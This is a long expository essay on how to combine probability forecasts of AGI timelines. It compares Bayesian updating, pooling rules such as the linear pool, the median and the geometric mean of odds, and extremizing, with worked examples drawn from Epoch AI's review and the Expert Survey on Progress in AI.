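Full distributions help even more than single probabilities. In Aumann's coin example, someone who has seen a single head and someone who has seen three heads in four tosses both give two-thirds for the next toss. If they publish their whole distributions over the coin's bias, a listener can multiply the two and get the distribution of someone who saw four heads in five tosses, who would say five-sevenths, or 71%. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) shows more generally that, for opinions about objective chances, Upco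 in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own. It also argues that laypeople can sometimes use the rule to settle disagreements between experts. This is a good reason for AI forecasters to publish full distributions instead of medians.

*Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* objects that Morris's simple multiplicative rule gives a decision maker no way to express how much her assessment and the expert's depend on the same things. To correct for that, she has to calibrate the expert's information properly, which requires the complicated judgement about likelihoods that the rule was meant to spare her. If Nadia and the expert both formed their views by reading *AI 2027*, multiplying their odds would count the scenario twice.

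### The prior decides the direction

Two people each report a 33% chance of AGI by 2035 on independent evidence. What a listener should conclude depends on where they began.

| Prior that both people started from | What two reports of 33% imply |
|---|---|
| 10% | 69% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 33% | 33% |
| 50% | 20% |

The same 33% forecast for early AGI can reflect opposite evidence. Someone who started at 20% has found evidence for early AGI, while someone who started at 50% has found evidence against it.

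AI forecasters don't share a prior, so a listener needs to know each person's starting point. Suppose Nadia is at 20% and hears a forecast of 33% from an economist who started at 10% because sudden jumps in technology are rare. His evidence must have multiplied his odds by 4.5, and if it is independent of hers, she should go to 53%. If she instead hears 33% from an engineer who started at 50%, his evidence halved his odds, and she should drop to 11%. Even a rough statement such as "I used to think this was very unlikely" can be more useful than another decimal place in the forecast.

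This problem has its own mathematical literature. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) studies someone who combines two reported probabilities without knowing the prior or how the forecasters got their information, and compares the combined forecast with that of an all-knowing Bayesian. Readers of AI timelines usually lack the same knowledge as the person combining the forecasts.

### Ten estimates of 20%

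*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) goes wrong at this point. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply their probabilities for a series of necessary steps and arrive at 0.4%. By transformative AGI they mean AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and is already deployed on a large scale. They wrote the essay for a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The contest's judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between roughly 10% and 45%.

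In an appendix, they argue that reading essays like theirs should make the judges more confident that AGI won't arrive by then, even if the essays don't argue for a lower probability. In their example, a president asks ten advisers about a raid, and each answers 70%. He should stay at 70% if the advisers are clones with the same information, but go much higher if one has satellite data, another has broken a code and another has human sources. They add that pushing pooled forecasts away from 50% improved accuracy in a large forecasting tournament. They conclude that if ten essays from different perspectives all put the probability of transformative AGI at about 20%, a judge should go lower, perhaps to 10% or 7%.

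The formula supports lowering the judge's probability only if the essayists started above 20%. If they started at 20% and still say 20% after their research, they have found no net evidence either way, and the judge should stay at 20%. If they started lower, each has found some evidence that AGI will come by 2043, and the judge should raise the probability.

In the next appendix, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give their own starting point. They think transformative AGI is more like one face of a twenty-sided die than one side of a coin, which suggests a neutral first guess of 5%. They then list 22 ways the next two decades might go, two of which include transformative AGI, for a neutral guess of 9%. They use these figures to argue that 0.4% is less extreme than it looks, but the same figures reverse their claim about the ten essays.

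The next table shows by how much. The second column treats the ten essays as fully independent evidence. The last two columns assume they overlap so heavily that all ten carry only as much evidence as 1.6 or 1.9 independent forecasts. The table uses those values because they turn 20% into 10% and 7% when the starting point is 50%.

| Shared starting point | Ten independent forecasts of 20% | Worth about 1.6 forecasts | Worth about 1.9 forecasts |
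|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | More than 99.9% | 38% | 49% |
| 9% | 99.9% | 30% | 36% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | About one in a million | 10% | 7% |

If the neutral starting point is 9%, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders guess, the amount of evidence they have in mind would raise a judge's estimate from 20% to between 30% and 36%. They concede that neutral starting points are subjective, and that someone who listed twenty scenarios with AGI and two without it could defend 91%. The judge's estimate would then fall from 20% to between 1% and 3%. Their conclusion might still be right, but to reach it they would have to defend a high starting point, and the rest of their essay argues for a low one. The tournament result can't settle this, because it came from other questions, for which 50% may have been a reasonable neutral starting point.

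The second column is absurd, partly because forecasters share sources. No sensible judge would go to 99.9% or to one in a million after reading ten essays. *Tell Me Why* (2025) presents a model that gives each person's evidence less weight as the correlation between them grows. In that model, a correlation between 0.5 and 0.6 would be enough to reduce ten forecasts to the 1.6 or 1.9 used in the table.

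Another reason is that forecasters seldom have evidence about the outcome itself. Easwaran and colleagues describe two people who draw a coin from an urn that contains only fair coins and coins that land heads two-thirds of the time. Both give heads a 60% chance. Plain Upco takes them to 69%, although both know that no coin in the urn is that biased. Their evidence is about which kind of coin they drew, so they should apply the rule to that question, which gives a 63% chance of heads.

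Suppose everyone agrees that AGI has a 70% chance of arriving by 2035 if today's methods are good enough and a 10% chance if they aren't. Everyone also thinks there is a one-third chance that the methods are good enough, so they all start with a forecast of 30%. Ten people then each find independent evidence about the methods and raise their forecasts to 40%. The usual calculation, which multiplies the starting odds of AGI by the factor by which each person's odds rose, gives 97%. But the ten findings together show only that today's methods are almost certainly good enough, which justifies a forecast of just 70%. The remaining uncertainty is about wars, regulation, investment and luck, and none of the ten had any special information about those.

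The same correction helps with peers who have seen identical evidence, as most AI forecasters roughly have. Easwaran and colleagues consider two meteorologists who study the same data and both put the chance of rain at 55%. Each thinks the data support either 60% or 40%, and is 75% confident that it is 60%. Because they interpreted the data separately, their agreement should make them 90% confident that the data support 60%, which raises the chance of rain to 58%. Agreement between equally informed people is evidence in this case, though much weaker evidence than agreement between people with different sources.

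### Does disagreement narrow or widen a belief?

Combining whole timelines involves another choice that isn't apparent when people combine probabilities for a single date. Suppose Nadia's median for AGI is now 5 years away and Tom's is 20. Each has a log-normal distribution, a bell curve over the logarithm of the number of years, so the median is equally likely to be too high or too low by a factor of two. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1 in natural logarithms. Nadia's 80% interval runs from 1.4 to 18 years and Tom's from 5.6 to 72.

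A listener with no opinion of her own could treat the two medians as readings of the same quantity, each with an independent error of known size. The logarithms of 5 and 20 are 1.61 and 3.00. Their average is 2.30, the logarithm of 10, so the combined median is 10 years. Averaging two independent errors halves the variance, which reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.71. An 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.91, on each side. That is a factor of about 2.5, so the interval runs from 4 to 25 years.

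Multiplying Nadia's curve by Tom's and rescaling the result gives the same answer. Morris's later paper, *Combining Expert Judgments*, proved that a decision maker should combine her own distribution with a calibrated expert's in this way.

Alternatively, the listener could suppose that one of their analyses is right and the other is worthless, without knowing which. She should then use an equal mixture of the two curves. Its median is also 10 years, but its 80% interval runs from about 2 to 48 years.

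| | Median | 80% interval | Chance of AGI within 5 years | Chance it takes over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 5 years | 1.4 to 18 | 50% | 2% |
| Tom | 20 years | 5.6 to 72 | 8% | 24% |
| Independent errors of known size | 10 years | 4 to 25 | 16% | 2% |
| Equal mixture | 10 years | 2 to 48 | 29% | 13% |

A listener who hears two people disagree ends up more certain than either of them under the first method and less certain under the second. Reporting only the median hides this difference, even though the chance of AGI within five years is nearly twice as high in the mixture.

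The narrow interval is right for a surveyor with two good instruments, but oddly, its width doesn't depend on how much the readings disagree. If Nadia's median had been 2 years and Tom's 50, the same arithmetic would give a combined median of 10 years and an interval of 4 to 25 years, which excludes both of their medians. A surveyor whose instruments differed by a factor of 25 would decide that at least one of them was faulty. The formula doesn't allow for that possibility, because it treats the size of the errors as known.

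Suppose instead that the listener isn't sure how large the errors are. She gives equal chances to a standard deviation of 1 for both forecasters and a standard deviation of 2 for both. Medians of 5 and 20 are about as far apart as the smaller errors would produce, so the chance she gives to the larger errors falls to 42%. Even so, her 80% interval widens to about 3 to 35 years. With medians of 2 and 50, the chance of larger errors rises to 78% and the interval runs from about 2 to 51 years. Greater disagreement now makes her less certain because it is evidence that the forecasters are unreliable.

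Lindley's *Reconciliation of Probability Distributions* handles this by replacing the normal distribution with a t-distribution, which has fatter tails. Averaging normal distributions over many possible error sizes, instead of just two, produces such a distribution. The listener doesn't have to decide exactly how unreliable each person is, but she has to give more probability to dates that both of them would find surprising.

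AI timelines are much closer to this case than to the surveyor's. Sarma and colleagues point out that experts are hard to calibrate because they have no track record of predicting AGI. A surveyor can measure the same distance twenty times and see how much the readings vary. But asking Tom again reveals very little about the size of his error because, as Lindley and colleagues observe, people remember what they said last time. His stated standard deviation of 1 is only his own opinion of how wrong he might be.

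The equal mixture isn't always the right answer either. It would be too wide if Nadia and Tom had each spent a year gathering different evidence and had well-tested methods for turning it into dates. It could be too narrow if both were wrong in ways that neither distribution allows for. Any confidence gained from combining their forecasts also depends heavily on whether their errors are independent. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* works out a normal model with dependence and finds that the combined distribution is quite sensitive to the dependence. If the errors in this example have a correlation of 0.8, even the version with known error sizes gives an interval of about 3 to 34 years, and Tom's forecast adds very little certainty to Nadia's.

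## Which rule should combine many forecasts into one?

Someone with two forecasts can try to work out how the forecasters' errors are related. That is rarely practical with twenty forecasts or hundreds of survey answers, so most people combine them with a simple formula called a pooling rule.

### Five ways to pool

Suppose three forecasters give 70%, 30% and 5% for AGI by 2035.

| Rule | Method | Result |
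|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | Average the probabilities | 35% |
| Median | Take the middle probability | 30% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Multiply the odds, take the cube root and convert back | 27% |
| The same, extremized | Raise the pooled odds to a power above 1, here 1.5 | 19% |

The three forecasts correspond to odds of 7 to 3, 3 to 7 and 1 to 19. The 70% and the 30% cancel, so the product is 1/19. Its cube root is 0.375, which is a probability of 27%. For n forecasters with equal weights:

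pooled odds = (product of the n people's odds)^(1/n)

Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer as taking the geometric mean of the odds, so statisticians also call this method logarithmic pooling. Extremizing pushes the pooled probability further from 50%, on the assumption that each forecaster had only part of the evidence and was too cautious. In the example, raising the pooled odds of 0.375 to the power of 1.5 gives odds of 0.23, or a probability of 19%.

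These rules all start from a fixed date. Someone who has each forecaster's whole timeline can instead fix a probability and average the years by which the forecasters reach it, which statisticians call averaging quantiles. In the earlier pair of bell curves, Nadia's median was 5 years away and Tom's was 20. Nadia reaches 90% probability at 18 years and Tom at 72, so the combined forecast reaches it at 45.

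| Rule | Median | 80% interval | AGI within 5 years | Over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 10 years | 2 to 48 | 29% | 13% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 10 years | 3 to 34 | 23% | 7% |
| Averaging years | 12.5 years | 3.5 to 45 | 18% | 12% |

Averaging medians gives a lot of influence to anyone with a very late date. If Tom's median moved from 20 years to 200, the averaged median would jump to over 100 years, even though Nadia would still see a 50% chance of AI arriving within five. The linear pool's median would move to about 32 years.

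### Updating before or after pooling

Statisticians often judge these rules by whether forecasters get the same answer when they update on new evidence before pooling their forecasts as when they update after. For example, the evidence might be a test result that all three forecasters think is three times as probable if AGI arrives by 2035 as if it doesn't.

| Rule | Update, then pool | Pool, then update |
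|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 52% | 62% |
| Median | 56% | 56% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 53% | 53% |
| The same, extremized | 54% | 41% |

A rule is externally Bayesian if updating everyone's forecasts on new evidence and then combining them gives the same result as combining them first and then updating. The geometric mean of odds meets this condition because tripling everyone's odds triples their geometric mean. The median meets it on a yes-or-no question because the update leaves the forecasters in the same order. For whole distributions, *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) cites a proof that only logarithmic pooling with weights adding up to one meets it, among rules that set the group's probability for each outcome using only the members' probabilities for that outcome.

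This property is less compelling than it sounds, because new evidence also shows which forecasters to trust, since some expected it more than others did. Say the test result had a 60% chance of appearing if AGI arrives by 2035 and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The forecaster at 70% would have given it a 48% chance of appearing, and the others 32% and 22%. If the linear pool's weights change in proportion to those chances, updating before pooling gives 62%, the same as pooling before updating. So the linear pool lacks the property only when its weights stay fixed, which makes little sense for someone trying to find out which forecaster is right.

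A drawback of the geometric mean is that its result can depend on whether a period is pooled whole or in parts. Suppose the three forecasters give probabilities of 40%, 10% and 1% for AGI before 2030, and 30%, 20% and 4% for AGI from 2030 to 2035. Pooling each period separately gives 8% and 14%, which add up to 22%, but pooling the forecasters' totals (70%, 30% and 5%) gives 27%. The linear pool gives 17% and 18%, which add up to 35%, the same as pooling the totals. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) notes that no formula can have both this consistency and external Bayesianity. It also reports Lindley's objection to pooling in general, that a pooled distribution isn't any one person's belief and needn't behave like one.

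The choice of rule also depends on who has seen the evidence. If only one of the three forecasters sees the test result and triples her odds, the geometric mean rises from 27% to 35%, whereas it would rise to 53% if all three saw it and did the same. But if her evidence is real and new to the others, the group should update on it fully. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) credits the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List with showing that shared information favours geometric pooling and private information favours multiplying odds, as in the shared-prior formula.

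### The case for the geometric mean of odds

Jaime Sevilla, another co-founder of Epoch AI, has argued that people should use the geometric mean of odds by default. One of his reasons is that the linear pool barely responds to differences between small probabilities. If one forecaster says 10%, the linear pool gives almost the same result whether another says 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, although a forecaster would need evidence ten times as strong to justify the lower number. He also cites external Bayesianity and the track record of the geometric mean.

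*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) compared rules using forecasts from more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds beat both the linear pool and the median, and an extremized version did better still. A later comparison on 847 resolved Metaculus questions measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. When recent forecasts got more weight, the geometric mean scored 0.116, the median 0.121 and the linear pool 0.122. Without that weighting, the scores were 0.130, 0.134 and 0.138. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved accuracy about twice as much as switching from the worst of these rules to the best.

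Other data show small differences too. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that the median generally beat the mean in pools of thirty tournament forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found almost no difference between the two in pools of ten AI-generated forecasts (0.1138 against 0.1140).

The geometric mean may also have won because many of the forecasters in these comparisons were underconfident, a reason that doesn't carry over to other groups. It usually gives a more extreme answer than the linear pool, and any rule that made these forecasts more extreme would have helped. Sevilla tried to separate this effect from the merits of the rule itself by extremizing both rules with whatever factor worked best for each. The geometric mean then did slightly better on the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and tied on the Brier score.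 That is some evidence for the rule itself, though he chose the factors after seeing the outcomes.

The choice of score matters because each pooling rule suits a different one. Suppose two experts say 10% and 50%, and someone plans to pick one of them at random. Under the Brier score, the linear pool's 30% guarantees the largest improvement over that plan whichever way the question resolves, while under the logarithmic score the geometric mean's 25% does. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) describes the general correspondence between scoring rules and pooling rules. So people have this reason to prefer the geometric mean only if they care about the difference between 1% and 0.01%.

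### One very low estimate

Ord objects that the geometric mean lets one very low estimate dominate a decision. If two experts give a gamble a 10% and a 0.1% chance of paying off, the linear pool is about 5% and the geometric mean is 1%. A gamble that pays 500 is better than a certain gain of 10 whenever its chance of success is above 2%, so the two rules lead to opposite choices. If the lower estimate drops to one in a billion, the geometric mean falls to about 0.001%. The gamble then looks worse than the certain 10 even with a prize of 500,000, although one of the two trusted experts still thinks it has a 10% chance of paying off.

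Defenders of the geometric mean reply that a well-calibrated expert would never give a probability of one in a billion without overwhelming evidence. Ord answers that scientists often do, because they build a model, calculate a tiny probability and report it without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong.

AI timelines are a milder case. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated a forecast of 0.4% step by step. Combining it with a forecast of 30% gives 15% under the linear pool and 4% under the geometric mean. If a few extra doubtful steps had lowered their result to 0.04%, the linear pool would still give 15%, but the geometric mean would drop to 1.3%. Nobody has a forecasting record on AGI that would justify caring so much about the difference between 0.4% and 0.04%. Ord's objection therefore seems strong for timelines, and anyone who uses the geometric mean should probably limit how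 extreme a single forecast can be.

The linear pool can mislead as well. Suppose two people put the chance of AGI arriving in any given year, if it hasn't already, at 10% and 0.1%. Averaging those rates gives about 5% a year, or an expected wait of about 20 years. But the two forecasts imply expected waits of 10 and 1,000 years, which average 505. Ord makes this point about the lifespan of an institution. Someone whose plans depend on the expected wait should calculate it under each forecast before averaging.

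### Which rule fits which forecasts?

The linear pool is exactly right when the forecasts come from mutually exclusive assumptions and one set of assumptions must be true. The laws of probability then require:

P(AGI by 2035) = P(case 1) × P(AGI by 2035 if case 1) + P(case 2) × P(AGI by 2035 if case 2) + …

In the earlier example about whether today's methods are good enough, a one-third chance of the 70% case and a two-thirds chance of the 10% case had to give 30%. A geometric mean of the odds with the same weights would give 23%, which contradicts those probabilities. Experts' forecasts differ from these cases because a careful expert has usually already allowed for the chance that her favourite model is wrong.

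Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, simulated using the wrong pooling rule for the situation. A gambler bets at even odds on a long series of questions, pooling two forecasts for each bet. The table shows how much slower his wealth grows, in bits per bet, than that of a gambler who knows the true probabilities. A loss of 0.089 bits per bet would leave him with about 54% of the other gambler's wealth after ten bets.

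| How the two forecasts are related | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds | Multiplying the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| They describe two alternative cases, and only one applies | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| They rest on independent evidence and a shared prior of 50% | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Both are overconfident, with odds of 16 to 1 where the evidence justifies 4 to 1 | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

The geometric mean is never the worst of the three, so it is a sensible default when you don't know how the forecasts are related. However, the loss of 0.002 comes from fairly moderate forecasts. If Ord's 10% and 0.1% were alternative cases, the same calculation would give a loss of almost 0.06.

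Tammet and colleagues also prove that, for two forecasts, all three rules give more than 50% exactly when the forecasts add up to more than 100%. So the choice of rule hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether AGI by 2035 is more likely than not, but it matters a great deal to a government that would start preparing at a 10% chance.

### When extremizing helps

Baron, Ungar and colleagues (2014) give two reasons for extremizing a pooled forecast. First, random errors pull the average probability toward the middle, because a forecaster who should say 97% has much more room to err downward than upward. This affects the linear pool but not the median, and arguably not the geometric mean of odds. Second, forecasters know that they lack some of the evidence, so each gives a more cautious probability than the group's combined evidence warrants. This affects all three rules. Satopää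 and Ungar (2015) prove in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* that a weighted average of differing forecasts is always suboptimal, because it doesn't reflect the forecasters' combined information.

The right exponent depends on how much information the forecasters share. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) shows this with a model of partly overlapping sources. In the example of three forecasts, an exponent of 1 treats the forecasters as having the same evidence and gives 27%. An exponent of 3 treats them as having entirely separate evidence and a shared prior of 50%, and gives 5%. An exponent of 1.5 treats the three together as knowing as much as one and a half independent forecasters.

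Shared evidence can even reverse the correction. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) gives an example that works like Aumann's coin of unknown bias. One expert has seen two heads and says 75% for the next toss. Another has seen one head and one tail and says 50%. Their average is 62.5%. If they saw four different tosses, three landed heads and the right answer is 67%, which is more extreme than the average. But if they both saw one of the heads, only two of three tosses landed heads and the right answer is 60%, so the average needs to move toward 50%.

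Lichtendahl and colleagues also argue that a forecast should move away from the base rate that everyone started with, which may be far from 50%. It rains on about 10% of days in Phoenix, so a 40% forecast there is more extreme than a 30% forecast, despite being closer to 50%. For AGI, this can reverse the direction of the correction. If the three forecasters all started at 10%, an exponent of 1.5 raises their pooled 27% to 41% instead of lowering it to 19%.

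Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, looked for a rule that performs well even in the worst case. They assumed that each forecaster's evidence adds less the more one already knows, which excludes puzzles like Lewis's two coins. They scored each rule by the share of the possible improvement over the prior that it guarantees. With two forecasters, picking one at random guarantees 50%, averaging guarantees 71%, and averaging and then extremizing away from a known prior guarantees 76%. With seven, the figures are 14%, 25% and 31%. The best extremizing factor, which multiplies the average's distance from the prior, approaches √3 (about 1.7) as the number of forecasters grows. But if nobody knows the prior, no method can do much better than averaging.

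An exponent that improves forecasts on one set of questions can worsen them on another. An exponent of 2.5 is well within the range that had worked on the geopolitical questions, but on the 847 Metaculus questions it worsened the logarithmic score of the geometric mean from 0.370 to 0.386. Sevilla then tried 1.5 on recent questions, and it scored best. A critic pointed out that some exponent will always look good in hindsight unless the forecasts were already perfectly calibrated. Metaculus's own measure showed its community to be 22% underconfident before 2020 and only 4% afterwards, so an exponent fitted to the early years would have overcorrected later. When the critic repeatedly refitted the exponent to the previous hundred questions, it gave almost no advantage on the last two hundred or so questions.

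Extremizing is poorly suited to AI timelines because forecasters share much of their evidence and started from different priors, and no AGI questions have resolved that could be used to estimate how much to extremize. It might make sense for a group of company employees who each know about a different unreleased model, provided someone also knows what each employee believed before learning about that model.

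### Epoch AI's weighted review

In 2023 Epoch AI published a review that applied different rules to different kinds of timeline. The review's dates are now mainly of historical interest, but few reviews describe their pooling so openly. Eight staff members weighted ten forecasts, and Epoch averaged their weights.

Five of the forecasts came from explicit models. Cotra's biological anchors model estimates how much computation AI needs from comparisons with brains and evolution. Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors model treats AI research as a long series of attempts that have all failed so far. The other three are based on past transformations of the economy, the feasibility of emulating a human brain, and the rate of important discoveries in AI. The other five forecasts were judgments: Cotra's own updated forecast, one by the writer Holden Karnofsky, the Metaculus forecast, a 2022 survey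 of AI researchers, and a forecast by Samotsvety, a team with a strong record in forecasting contests.

| Forecast | Weight | Chance by 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 0.50 | 47% | 2052 |
| Semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 11% | After 2100 |
| Economic transformations | 0.16 | 8% | After 2100 |
| Brain emulation | 0.03 | 25% | 2064 |
| Rate of discoveries | 0.03 | 8% | After 3000 |
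| **Models, linear pool** | | **27%** | **2089** |
| Samotsvety | 0.40 | 60% | 2043 |
| Metaculus | 0.23 | 63% | 2039 |
| Cotra | 0.17 | 60% | 2040 |
| Karnofsky | 0.12 | 44% | 2060 |
| Survey of AI researchers | 0.08 | 40% | 2059 |
| **Judgments, geometric mean of odds** | | **57%** | **2045** |

Epoch AI used the linear pool for the models because each starts from different assumptions, and a model's weight can represent the probability that its assumptions are right. It used the geometric mean for the judgments because those forecasters had already taken everything they knew into account. The reasoning is sound, but it applies only loosely to the models because their assumptions can be true together. Brain emulation and ordinary machine learning could both turn out to be feasible, and the semi-informative priors model includes no assumption about how AI will be built, so it is compatible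 with all the others.

The 44-year gap between the two medians seems to come from the models themselves, several of which assign a large probability to AI taking centuries, rather than from the use of two rules. In the table, both rules give 57% by 2050 for the judgments. For the models, a geometric mean would give about 24%, so using it for both groups would have left them at least as far apart.

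Epoch AI warns that the pooled timelines depend on the weights and even more on the pooling method, especially for the models. At least for the chance of arrival by 2050, though, the weights seem to matter more than the choice between these two rules. One staff member gave biological anchors a weight of 0.83, and another gave it 0.14. The linear pool of the models gives about a 41% chance by 2050 with the first person's weights and 16% with the second's. The models' median is also sensitive to small changes in the probabilities, because their pooled curve is so flat. It rises by only about half a percentage point a year between 2050 and 2100, so a five-point change moves the median by roughly a decade.

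A reader also cannot average 2089 and 2045 as if they were separate opinions, because Cotra's thinking has the largest weight among the models and also appears among the judgments, and Karnofsky drew on several of the models for his forecast.

### One survey, two summaries

The 2047 median for HLMI comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research organisation AI Impacts has run several times. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers. The original analysis fitted a curve to each person's answers, took the linear pool of the curves, and reported the automation of all tasks separately from the automation of all occupations. Adamczewski combined the two questions, reasoning that they ask about nearly the same thing, and used the median instead of the linear pool.

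| Summary of the 2023 answers | 20% likely by | 50% likely by | 80% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, linear pool | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, linear pool | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The headline date moves from 2047 to 2073 even though nobody changed their forecast. Much of that shift must come from including the occupation question, which had much later answers. Using the median instead of the linear pool has a separate effect. Adamczewski found that, for every milestone he examined, the median lowers the probability of early arrival and raises the probability of eventual arrival, which makes the group look more certain.

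The individual answers show why. For the automation of all occupations by 2040 or 2060, most respondents gave very low probabilities and a minority gave high ones. The minority pulls up the linear pool but hardly affects the median. For 2080 and 2100, the answers cluster near 0% and near 100%, so the median depends mainly on which cluster is slightly larger and reflects very little of the other. The interval from 2048 to 2103 therefore greatly understates how much respondents disagreed. For 2048, a quarter of them gave less than 1% and another quarter gave more than 60%.

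Other rules worked poorly on these data. Many respondents answered 0% or 100%, and a single 0% makes the geometric mean of odds zero, however many people disagree. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) returns 50% by convention when a pool contains both a 0% and a 100%, which would be useless for a survey where that happens for nearly every year. Capping extreme answers solves the problem, but the result then depends heavily on the caps. Adamczewski found that the linear pool roughly matched a geometric mean with answers capped at 10% and 90%. Averaging years was worse. Asked when the automation of all occupations would be 50% likely, the median respondent said in 70 years, while the mean answer was about 784,000 years.

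Adamczewski chose the median mainly because it gives the same result whether applied to years or to probabilities, and had very low confidence that it was an improvement. For someone who must prepare for early arrival, the linear pool seems the better choice. If any of these researchers might be the one who is right, the minority who assign high probabilities to early arrival should count in proportion to their number, but the median largely discards their forecasts. AI Impacts announced the re-analysis in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and released the code, so readers can try other rules on the same answers.

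Adamczewski was much more confident that any pooled curve should be shown alongside the range of individual answers. He also recommended giving two points on the curve, such as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, instead of a single median year. Papers that cite the survey have tended to leave out its later dates. Of the seven he found that reported either of the original results, six gave only the earlier dates for tasks, and one also gave the later dates for occupations.

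## How much evidence is there in a community's agreement?

Anyone who pools forecasts has to judge how many of them were reached independently. A hundred similar dates for AGI are strong evidence if each person worked out their own, but if ninety-nine people are repeating the hundredth, the dates are only as much evidence as that one person's forecast, whichever pooling rule is used.

### Followers, copyists and critics

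Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked what a novice should make of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Suppose the guru and a follower both say that AGI will arrive by 2035. The Bayes factor for hearing both of them is the product of two ratios:

(chance the guru says so if it's true ÷ chance he says so if it's false) × (chance the follower then agrees if it's true ÷ chance the follower then agrees if it's false)

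A blind follower is certain to agree with the guru whether he is right or wrong, so the second ratio is 1 and a listener who has already heard the guru shouldn't update again. The ratio is also 1 if the follower repeats the guru's view only 80% of the time, as long as she does so equally often when he is right and when he is wrong (0.8 ÷ 0.8). Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

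A colleague who checks the reasoning is more useful. In the earlier example, Nadia started at 30% and moved to 46% when an expert told her that AGI by 2035 was likely. Suppose a colleague of the expert then reads his analysis, and Nadia thinks the colleague would endorse it 90% of the time if AGI is coming by then and 60% of the time if it isn't. An endorsement has a Bayes factor of 1.5 and moves Nadia to 56%, compared with 63% for a second expert working alone. If the colleague had rejected the analysis, Nadia would have dropped to 18%. The endorsement is evidence only because the colleague might have rejected the analysis, so agreement is weak evidence in a group where people almost never dissent.

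Some philosophers think Goldman goes too far. In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that his formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. In 2013 Jennifer Lackey rejected the idea that completely dependent opinions count for nothing. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, illustrates Lackey's argument with three students in a logic exam. Anna gives one answer, Beth gives the opposite one, and Chad copies Beth. If Chad first checked Beth's working, or at least considered whether she was good at logic, his agreement supports her answer. If he copied her blindly, he was never her epistemic peer, so Lackey thinks we can ignore him without a special principle about dependence.

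Barnett keeps the principle but changes the test for dependence. A second opinion adds nothing if someone who knew the first could have predicted it with certainty. Suppose Beth is right five times in six and Chad catches half of her mistakes. He might have disagreed, so his agreement raises the chance that her answer is correct from 83% to 91%. If Chad's checks never lead him to change anything, the chance stays at 83%. Likewise, learning that Chad decided to rely on Beth is evidence that she is reliable, but once we know about that decision, the answer he copied from her adds nothing more.

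On this account, the judgments of people who have never met can still be dependent. In another of Barnett's examples, millions of people judge the sex of a chicken by its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody misapplies. One woman judges by the chicken's head movements, which is equally reliable. If she says it's female and the millions say it's male, the chicken is equally likely to be either.

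An accurate person can also add no new information. Someone who asks three independent friends and adopts the majority answer may be more reliable than any of them, but her answer doesn't help a listener who has already heard all three. Likewise, a person who reads every AI forecast and averages them could be the best single person to ask and still add nothing to a pool that already contains those forecasts.

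Lackey and Barnett disagree less in practice than in principle, since both give some weight to deference when people choose carefully whom to trust. If forty people defer to Cotra, each for their own reasons, their choices are some evidence about her judgement, but not forty further pieces of evidence about AI.

### The effective number of forecasters

Most forecasters are neither copyists nor fully independent. Suppose n of them make errors of the same typical size, with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation r. The average of their forecasts then has an error variance of:

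σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

The average of k independent forecasters would have a variance of σ² ÷ k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasters that the group is worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation of errors | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | 1,000 forecasters | Upper limit (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
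| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied such limits, paying special attention to normally distributed errors, and described them as remarkably low. The limits exist because averaging cancels only the part of each error that belongs to one person. Suppose each forecaster's date is typically off by 10 years. If their errors are independent, the average of 100 forecasts is typically off by one year. With a correlation of 0.5, it is off by about seven years, because half of the variance is common to everyone. If all the forecasters rely on tests that exaggerate what AI can do in real work, the average will exaggerate it too. (AI systems that make forecasts probably share errors as well, since they learn from much the same text.)

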